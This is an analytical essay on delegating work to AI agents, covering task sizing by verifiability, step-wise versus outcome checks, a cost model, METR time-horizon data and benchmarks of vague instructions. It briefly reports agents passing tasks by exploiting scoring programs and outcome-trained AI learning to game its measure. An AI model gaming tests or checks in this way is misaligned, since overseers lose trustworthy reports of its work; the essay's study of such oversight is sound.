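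This gives PicoShare's users someone to blame if their files leak, but it doesn't deter the agent. It works only by giving the owner a reason to check the work, which brings back some of the effort that handing over the whole goal was meant to save. It would help if the finished work were easy to check. The compiler partly was, because it could be compared with GCC, but PicoShare's owner has nothing similar to compare the new feature with.

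## The case for sizing tasks by what can be checked

PicoShare's owner has no equivalent of GCC to compare the passphrase feature with, but can still check much of it in parts. One automated test can search the database for readable passphrases. Another can try to download a protected file without the passphrase from every address that serves files. People who hold the third view would divide the feature into results like these, each with its own check, and no further. They have no preferred task size, so they would accept a whole compiler as one task if the tests were good enough, but would consider an hour's work too big if nobody could judge the result.

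### A rule for when to stop dividing

Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view, in a framework that covers delegation from describing a task to accepting the result. The delegator first considers 11 characteristics of the task, including its complexity, duration and cost, how much background the agent needs, and how bad a failure would be.

Verifiability and reversibility matter most in the later steps. When a result is easy to verify, as a formal proof is, the delegator doesn't need to trust the agent, because bad work will fail the check. When a result is hard to verify, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or a lot of human supervision. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or making a financial trade, call for tighter limits on the agent than writing a draft does.

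The delegator then divides the task using contract-first decomposition, which means splitting any piece whose output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify. The delegator may draft several divisions, compare their likely success, cost and duration, and keep the rejected ones in case circumstances change. Each final piece has an agreement specifying what the agent must deliver and how someone will verify it.

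A delegator can monitor only the outcome of an agent's work or also the process, meaning the intermediate states and methods. Monitoring the process takes more resources, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend it for tasks that are long, critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors.

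How to respond to a failed check depends on whether the change can be undone. If PicoShare's new upload form fails its test, another agent can try again, but if a change to the live database fails, the agent should stop at once or call a person.

The framework also gives reasons not to divide tasks too far. Describing, agreeing on and verifying each piece takes effort, so short, predictable, low-stakes tasks below a "complexity floor" should skip the procedure. People asked to verify too many small steps may also start approving them without looking. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine steps through and ask for a justification or manual intervention only when the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

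Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and its central rule has a gap because dividing a task doesn't always make it easier to check. If nobody can agree whether a logo is compelling, judging its letters one at a time won't help. Even when every part passes its check, the whole may not work. PicoShare's owner would catch the old download address only if one of the pieces were "every address that serves a file". The rule is therefore more useful for deciding where to divide a task than for deciding how many pieces to make.

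Others have started to build on this rule. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies it to whole platforms for personal agents and examines whether the agents keep producing verifiable results through later tasks, feedback and changes in their surroundings.

### Small pieces that people can judge

The idea of dividing work until people can judge each piece is older than today's agents. The research organisation Ought spent years studying whether people could solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the overall problem, an approach it called factored cognition.

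Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment about delegation. A person with a computer can answer many questions in 15 minutes, but can't answer one about an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a hierarchy could solve. If it could solve most problems, developers could train an AI on the small steps and apply it repeatedly. This is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for AI alignment.

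Ought also tried this with people. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which participants worked on programming problems in ten-minute turns. In one problem about prime numbers, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime was a good ten-minute task because someone could do it without understanding the full problem.

Stuhlmüller and Byun connected factored cognition to oversight in the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (Ought, April 2022). Developers can train an AI system by adjusting it until its final results score well, or they can build it from steps that people understand, and supervise each step. The essay compares the second approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although nobody had seen a telescope like it succeed.

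The essay gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. First, the outcomes of some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, come too late to learn from. Second, an AI trained on an outcome measure will eventually learn to game it. Stuhlmüller and Byun were writing about training, but someone who delegates a task faces a similar choice between checking the result and checking the steps.

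They also admit that on any single measure, developers can almost always do better by training the whole system for the final result. Systems trained this way had already outperformed structured ones in image recognition and language processing. People make much the same argument for handing over whole goals.

### What step-by-step checks catch

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence for checking steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained language models on grade-school maths problems. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others learned from people's worked solutions or from their judgments of each step.

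The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers, 16.6% and 14.8% in one comparison. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had learned from final answers alone, compared with 3.8% when it had learned from judgments of each step. A right answer with a wrong step is the mathematical version of a silent defect, because checking the final answer won't reveal it.

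The exact figures are uncertain. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%, depending on whether both human raters or only one had to flag a mistake. Most of the benefit was also achievable using final answers alone. When a second model learned from those answers to score solutions, and the first model trained on its scores, the share fell to 5.5%.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the result in mathematics. This kind of feedback has become more important for agents as their tasks have grown longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about any particular step. Most of the methods it covers are designed to get feedback on the steps without paying people to label them.

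However, it is harder to tell which step of an agent's work was wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work, then measured how often they found the first wrong step. Training improved their average accuracy at this on agent tasks by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and less even gain than in mathematics. According to the paper, this is because judging a mathematical answer usually means checking every step, whereas agents often fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, so every step they did take may be correct.

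Ought (2020) describes the same problem in an experiment with human judges. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made true and false claims about them. They backed each claim with subclaims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. An argument passed only if every step passed.

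Across 49 arguments, the judges beat chance. At the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, they accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Judges disagreed so much that other reasonable settings gave much worse results. Under one of them, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one argument, the subclaims showed that the reviewer was glad a film banned in China was spreading, but not that the reason was its political message.

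True claims failed for a different reason, which is that short quotes can lose an impression built up over a longer passage. A reviewer can spend two paragraphs making a film sound innovative without saying so in any one sentence. Ought thought larger trees would help. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it tests the third view fairly directly. The judges had the most trouble noticing what was missing, and the old PicoShare address is the same kind of omission.

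### Adding up the cost of a division

A simple calculation shows where the three views differ. Suppose someone divides a job into *n* equal pieces. The total cost in hours, apart from doing the work and reading it, is

*n*·*f* + *n*·*q*·[*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)·*L*].

- *f* is the fixed cost of each piece, such as describing it and setting up a review.
- *q* is the chance that the agent gets a piece wrong.
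- *d* is the chance that the review catches the error.
- *r* is the cost of repairing an error that the review catches.
- *L* is the loss from an error that the review misses.

This example uses invented numbers for an eight-hour job that can be split into pieces. Each piece has a fixed overhead of 0.15 hours, or nine minutes. The agent's chance of success halves with every eight hours of work, so its chance of failing on a piece of *x* hours is *q* = 1 − 2^(−*x*/8). Repairing a piece takes a quarter of its length. Reviewers catch 40% of errors in an eight-hour piece, 70% in a two-hour piece and 90% in a half-hour piece.

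If a missed error takes up 20 hours, handing over the whole job takes up an average of 0.15 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20), or about 6.6 hours. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| Pieces | Length of each | Chance each fails | Chance the review catches it | Cost if a missed error loses 20 hours | Cost if it loses 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 50% | 40% | 6.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
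| 4 | 2 hours | 16% | 70% | 4.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 0.5 hours | 4% | 90% | 3.8 hours | 2.6 hours |

If a missed error loses less than about 2.5 hours, doing the whole job at once takes the least total time of these three sizes, counting the time lost to missed errors. Four pieces take the least if it loses between about 2.5 and 13.4 hours, and 16 pieces take the least if it loses more. When a missed error loses little time, 16 pieces take more than twice as long as the other sizes, because their fixed overhead alone is 2.4 hours.

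In this example, dividing the job doesn't make the agent more reliable, since the chance that every piece comes out right is 50% in all three rows. Small pieces do better at high stakes only because reviewers catch more of the errors. If reviewers caught 70% at every size, the totals with a 20-hour loss would be about 3.9, 4.6 and 6.5 hours, and handing over the whole job would give the lowest total. This is partly because the formula counts *L* once for each failed piece, so an eight-hour piece with three missed errors adds no more to the total than one with a single missed error.

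The fixed time per piece matters almost as much. If automated tests caught errors as often as the reviewers in the example, but cut that time from nine minutes to just over one (0.02 hours), sixteen pieces would take the least time overall, even with a two-hour loss. The total would be about 0.5 hours, compared with 1.0 for the whole job. Someone who wants small tasks therefore gains more from good tests than from dividing the work again.

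People who favour small tasks expect *q* to rise and *d* to fall quickly as tasks grow. Those who favour whole goals expect capable agents to keep *q* low on long tasks, and they count the work of dividing a goal and the waiting as part of *f*. Those who hold the third view would estimate *d* and *L* for each job rather than make a general assumption about size.

Measurements could settle some of this. How quickly agents' success falls on longer tasks determines *q*. Unclear instructions also raise *q*, while clearer ones take time to write and so raise *f*. Splitting a task may add errors where the pieces meet, which would make *q* for each piece higher than the example assumes. The value of *d* depends on whether people catch more errors in smaller deliveries and whether approving a plan or a step gives them any real control. Each approval also adds to *f*. Broad instructions mainly affect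 *L*, because an agent that does things nobody asked for can cause more damage.

### Two models of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a similar model and tested it on people. They first watched eight participants supervise real agents. The participants usually checked the final result, went back through the steps to diagnose any error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model predicts how long this process takes and places checks where they save the most time.

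One of the paper's examples has five actions, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed the first action, the best plan is to check after the second and third, then let the last two run together. The best spacing depends on how reliable the next few actions are, so the pieces between checks need not be the same size.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the model's intermediate checks, they finished 13.54% faster on average than when they checked only at the end, and each check took 38% less time. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Of the participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

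This is good evidence that well-placed checks can save more time than they take, at least with agents as unreliable as these, which had roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without an error. But the model accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that a person who checks a step judges it correctly, which amounts to setting *d* at 100%. In the earlier observations, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, two of which involved hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong.

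A person may also lose much less from a failure than others do. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs the effort of checking against their own loss from failure, which differs from their employer's, so even a perfectly rational worker may check less than the employer would want. In the model, it is usually best to delegate either everything or nothing, so two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors can end up working in completely different ways.

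If a missed error in the eight-hour job takes two hours of the PicoShare owner's time but 20 hours of the users' time in total, an owner who considers only their own time will hand over the whole job, because that takes very slightly less time than splitting it into four pieces. When the users' loss is counted instead, handing over the whole job takes 6.6 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for 16 pieces.

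### Work without obvious checks

One objection is that some work has no parts that anyone can check. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of a task that is hard to verify. Ordinary writing is also hard to divide into checkable parts. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, notes that a passage can have many good versions and no single correct one. Its method therefore has to score passages for quality instead of marking them right or wrong, and choosing how long to make them is a central difficulty.

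Ought replies that people can often check how someone reached a conclusion even when they can't check the conclusion itself. Its example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. There is no known correct answer to compare the review against, but each study raises smaller questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether it studied similar people. A reviewer can also check whether the agent excluded the studies that failed these tests.

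## How fast success falls as tasks get longer

The cost example for the eight-hour job assumed that the agent's chance of success halves with every eight hours of work. At that rate, a half-hour piece fails only 4% of the time, which explains much of the low cost of small pieces in that example. Measurements of real agents suggest a flatter curve, with short tasks failing more often than the example assumed and very long ones failing less often.

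### How METR draws the curve

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The tasks are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. About four engineers typically attempt each task. However, 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so METR uses a time provided by an expert.

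Each agent then gets six tries at every task, within a limit on time and tokens. METR looks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and people review suspicious runs before the results count.

The logistic curve that METR fits for each agent is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β·log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten hours to 20. Setting *p* to 50% gives a time horizon of 2^(α/β).

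*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's original set of tasks. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a four-hour horizon fails half the time on four-hour tasks and about 65% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

The real relationship is somewhat less smooth than METR's curve. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve, it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for an agent on average. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cutting a half-hour task down to a few minutes shouldn't make the agent much more likely to get it right. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's,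 mostly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

### The latest figures

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. It then found a mistake in its statistical fitting and corrected its results in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The test has few very long tasks, the times humans would need for many of them are guesses, and an agent that solves most of them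 gives little evidence of where its success would start to fall.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't say how often the models succeed at the week-long tasks, though METR's headline figures normally refer to a 50% success rate.

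This is a large change from the roughly two hours that the best agents managed in August 2025. The new figure is also less certain than the earlier ones, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The update also includes some open-ended tasks, on which agents did worse. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

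### A constant rate of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds 25% of the time, and one three times as long 12.5%.

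One reason to expect this is that a long task may be a series of subtasks that must all succeed. If the PicoShare feature were ten equal steps and the agent got each right 93.3% of the time, it would complete all ten about half the time. On this account, length itself causes the failures, because a longer task has more steps that can fail.

Comparing an agent's 80% and 50% horizons tests the model. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives *t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. A lower ratio means the success curve is flatter than the model predicts.

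The measured ratios are all lower. METR's average slope of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.20. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces figures from METR's report for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. The figures it reproduces for OpenAI's earlier o3 are 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. METR's original figures for Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of only 0.07.

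The Opus 4.6 ratio is the least reliable. If the 80% figure stayed the same, the ratio would be about 0.09 with the corrected 12 hours, and 0.20, a typical value, with 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval. But the estimates would have to be far off for the true ratio to be 0.32, and the other models' ratios are also below that.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds one parameter, *k*, to the model:

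*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, and most were around 0.6. At a *k* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The people who attempted the same tasks had a *k* of about 0.37, so if people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

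The three curves give quite different advice. The table applies them to an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 65% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |

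On a flatter curve, people gain less by making tasks shorter. To raise this agent's success from 50% to 80%, someone would have to cut a four-hour task to 77 minutes if the failure rate were constant, but to about 36 minutes if *k* is 0.6. On the flatter curve, the agent also has a low chance of completing a 16-hour task, rather than almost none.

This matters for the earlier example of splitting a job into 16 pieces. With *k* at 0.6 instead of a constant failure rate, and every other number unchanged, a half-hour piece fails 12% of the time rather than 4%. If a missed error loses 20 hours, the total time for the 16 pieces is then 6.6 hours, the same as for handing over the whole job, so splitting it no longer saves time. This assumes that a piece of a larger job fails as often as a separate task of the same length, which needs separate evidence.

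Nobody knows which curve is right for work that has to be very reliable. Ord's newer curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with METR's very slightly ahead, but Ord's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

### Tasks that are beyond an agent

Ord's title suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they work, but METR's data can't show that directly. The data record whether each run passed and how long the task takes a person, so the falling failure rate is inferred by comparing short tasks with different, longer ones.

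A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on the hard half of tasks, and with every 16 hours on the easy half. The hourly failure rate is constant within each half, but across all tasks the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. This happens because hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, while easy tasks account for almost all of the successes at long lengths.

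Taken to its extreme, this becomes the rival explanation, in which chance has little to do with whether an agent succeeds. Some tasks are beyond a given agent and others are well within its ability, and longer tasks are more likely to contain something it can't do.

GPT-5's results look similar. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

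If only length mattered, GPT-5 would have roughly a 50% chance on each task, and three independent tries would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if each try at a mixed task had a 50% chance, three tries would succeed on only about 63% of all the tasks, because retrying doesn't help with the ones that always fail.

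Across METR's whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent tried the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the tries were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length. Something about the task other than its length determines most of the outcomes.

The largest study of repeated tries, *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much the same with different agents. It analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which coding agents tried to fix real problems in software projects, and measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task. A score of 0 means that tries at the same task are no more alike than tries at different tasks, and 1 means that tries at the same task always have the same outcome. The four combinations of model and agent software scored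 between 0.71 and 0.82. If tasks' success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the score would be about 0.33.

Some of that clustering could come from task length, since the study didn't measure how long each task would take a person. An agent that always fixes five-minute problems and never fixes two-day ones would also score highly for clustering. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison is better evidence because it accounts for how long tasks take people.

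Whether a task is too hard for an agent also depends on the software around the model. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two pieces of agent software running the same model, Qwen3.5, on 7,102 shared tasks. SWE-agent solved 47% on average and OpenHands 33%. Tasks that were hard with one tended to be hard with the other, but changing the software made some of them solvable.

### Whether early steps give a failure away

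If failures happened at a constant rate, some runs would already be ruined early on, and a good observer might notice. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for signs of this 20,000 tokens into each run. In their main dataset, 88% of the agents still working had run a test by then, and a third had edited some code.

They trained several programs to predict from these early steps which tries would succeed. Given one successful and one failed try at the same task, the programs picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. After 40,000 tokens, the best result in the main dataset was 54%. When comparing tries at different tasks, a predictor that used only how often other tries at the same task had succeeded ranked 97% of pairs correctly.

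This could mean that the decisive errors come late, or that they come early and leave no sign these programs could detect. The most capable program was a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that was given only part of the record. Most of the others used simple counts, such as how many files the agent had opened, so a developer who knows the code might notice more.

In the main dataset, with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, agents that ran without interruption solved 46% of tasks. When the researchers simulated stopping the worst-looking half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and starting them again, the figure fell to 42%. Someone watching an agent may still catch a misunderstood request by checking early, but these results give little reason to restart an agent because its first steps look unpromising.

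### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model can keep carrying out a plan that it fully understands. They used only easy steps and supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. No turn is harder than another, so any fall in success must be due to the task's length.

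Errors compound as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't repair mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with 50% success is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in single-step accuracy can make the tasks a model can complete ten times longer.

In the experiment, models that made no mistakes on the first turn still failed over many turns, though larger models lasted longer. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. Accuracy dropped as the record grew even when it contained no errors, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy dropped further when the record showed models more of their own mistakes, and making the models larger didn't fix this.

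If each mistake makes later ones more likely, the failure rate should rise during a task, giving a *k* above 1. METR's data suggest that the rate falls instead. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may explain part of the difference, because earlier mistakes didn't make them more error-prone in the experiment. GPT-5 could also carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Coding agents can also detect some mistakes when a test fails, while models keeping the running total had no such signal.

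The experiment shows that length alone can cause failures when every step is easy. It can't show how many failures on real software tasks have this cause, because its task, adding numbers from a dictionary, was designed to leave out nearly everything that might make a task too hard for an agent.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

The results so far come from benchmarks, but *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives figures for research work that OpenAI staff hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

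| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures provide another test of the constant failure rate model, under which doubling a task's length squares its chance of success. Tasks in the longer band are about twice as long, so the model predicts that success would fall from 46% on the shorter tasks to about 21% on the longer ones in October, and from 23% to 5% in March. Success fell far less than that, to 35% in October and 13% in March.

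If we take the middle of each band, October's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon would be about 16 minutes on METR's curve and 10 on Ord's newer one, so the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon would be 0.12 or 0.07. Both 80% estimates are rough, since they extend a line through two points to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. But they agree with the low ratio for Opus 4.6. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the same data, also gives an adjusted 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer, perhaps because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real ones.

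The kind of task seems to affect success more than its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two bands of length. The kinds of task may also differ in length, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

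The success rate counts only tasks that agents completed without human help, so a task counts as a failure whether the agent needed one sentence of correction or got nowhere. The 54% of shorter tasks that agents didn't complete unaided in October therefore doesn't measure wasted work. To judge whether delegating those tasks was worthwhile, we would need to know how often people stepped in and how long it took them.

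The rise from March to October is also hard to interpret because staff chose which tasks to delegate. Success would rise without any improvement in the agents if staff learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it. But if staff began delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the second pattern, with agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Comparing tasks of similar length within each band corrects for some of this, but the lengths are estimates of human effort, and a three-hour task in October may be easier or harder than one in March.

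### Telling the two accounts apart

The evidence is strong enough to reject the simplest constant-failure-rate model, in which an agent's chance of success depends only on a task's length. It is weaker on whether the failure rate stays constant within a single task. If each task had its own constant rate, and those rates varied widely, the pooled results would look much as they do now.

METR's six tries per task are too few to distinguish an impossible task from a very difficult one, because an agent with a 10% success rate will fail all six more often than not. Ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures.

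Finding where failed runs go wrong would help even more. If an agent attempted the PicoShare feature 30 times and failed 15 times, someone could trace each failure to the earliest mistake the agent never repaired. If agents fail at a steady rate, these mistakes should be scattered through the work, with more of them in the parts that would take a person longer. If one part is beyond the agent, nearly all the failures should involve that part, such as the old download address.

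Researchers could also make a task longer without making it harder, for example by asking an agent to do the same passphrase check on ten similar pages instead of one. An agent that gets a single page right 93% of the time should get all ten right about half the time if its errors are independent. If its failures instead come from not understanding how PicoShare serves files, it should get all ten right about as often as it gets one right.

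The opposite experiment keeps the task the same length but gives the agent the hard part, by telling it that the old address exists. If success then rises from 50% to 90%, the owner should focus on finding that fact before delegating, and could reasonably delegate the rest as one task. If success barely changes, the errors have another cause, and shorter tasks or more frequent tests are more likely to help.

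## How much unclear instructions cost

Telling an agent about PicoShare's old download address makes the request clearer, but the feature still needs the same code. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started with complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, made parts of the instructions vague or removed them, and measured how much worse agents did.

### Removing the goal, the context or the limits

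The tasks are practical jobs such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Complete instructions contain a goal (the result wanted), context (the files, sources and tools the agent needs) and constraints (what it may and may not do). Each task also has six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, for example, the agent must report the number of lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, it must instead produce a suitable summary of the file. When the goal is missing, it knows which file to use but not what to produce.

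Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the intended task and follows the intended constraints.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
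| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents with an unclear goal or context usually didn't finish. Unclear context also raised token use by about 62%, perhaps because agents had to find and compare possible sources. Agents with unclear constraints finished about as often as usual but broke the rules. When the constraints were missing, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

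That zero is less bad than it looks, because the agents failed for breaking rules that nobody had told them about, and the researchers had deliberately given them tools that broke those rules. A new employee might have done the same. Still, the result is a warning against expecting an agent to fill the gaps in an incomplete contract by itself.

The study's design also partly explains the low scores for unclear goals. Nobody answered agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the complete version. This nearly tripled the success rate when the goal was missing but barely changed it when the constraints were missing. Assuming the replaced runs would have succeeded at the usual rate of 76.5%, these changes imply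 that agents asked in nearly a third of the runs with a missing goal but only about 4% of those with missing constraints.

This difference makes sense because an agent can tell when it lacks a goal, but has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of. The paper therefore recommends writing down permissions and limits first, then the desired result.

The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success on the complete versions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the unclear ones. The ranking on the unclear versions was the same in the estimates that assume someone answered the questions.

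### What predicts failure on ordinary bugs

AM-Bench's instructions have large, deliberate gaps, so its results show how much unclear instructions can hurt performance, not how much they usually do. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied the existing variation among 45,769 software tasks. One agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had tried each task about five times on average. The researchers trained programs to predict which tasks the agent would solve at least once.

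The programs used 54 measurements of the accepted fix, the repository (all the project's files) and the task description. The table gives the chance that the best program would rate a solved task as more likely to succeed than an unsolved one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Description only | 59.9% |
| Repository only | 83.9% |
| Accepted fix only | 84.6% |
| Fix and repository | 86.1% |
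| All three | 86.3% |

The strongest predictors of failure were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Someone delegating a task can't use most of this directly because the fix doesn't exist yet. The repository score may be slightly too high because tasks from one project could appear in both the training and the test data. The program could then learn that some projects are hard without learning why.

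The description adds almost nothing, but this doesn't show that clarity is unimportant. Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammar, such as how many pronouns a sentence contains and how many nouns each one could refer to. They didn't measure whether the description left out a necessary fact, so "Add passphrase protection to shared links" would rate as very clear even if it left one out.

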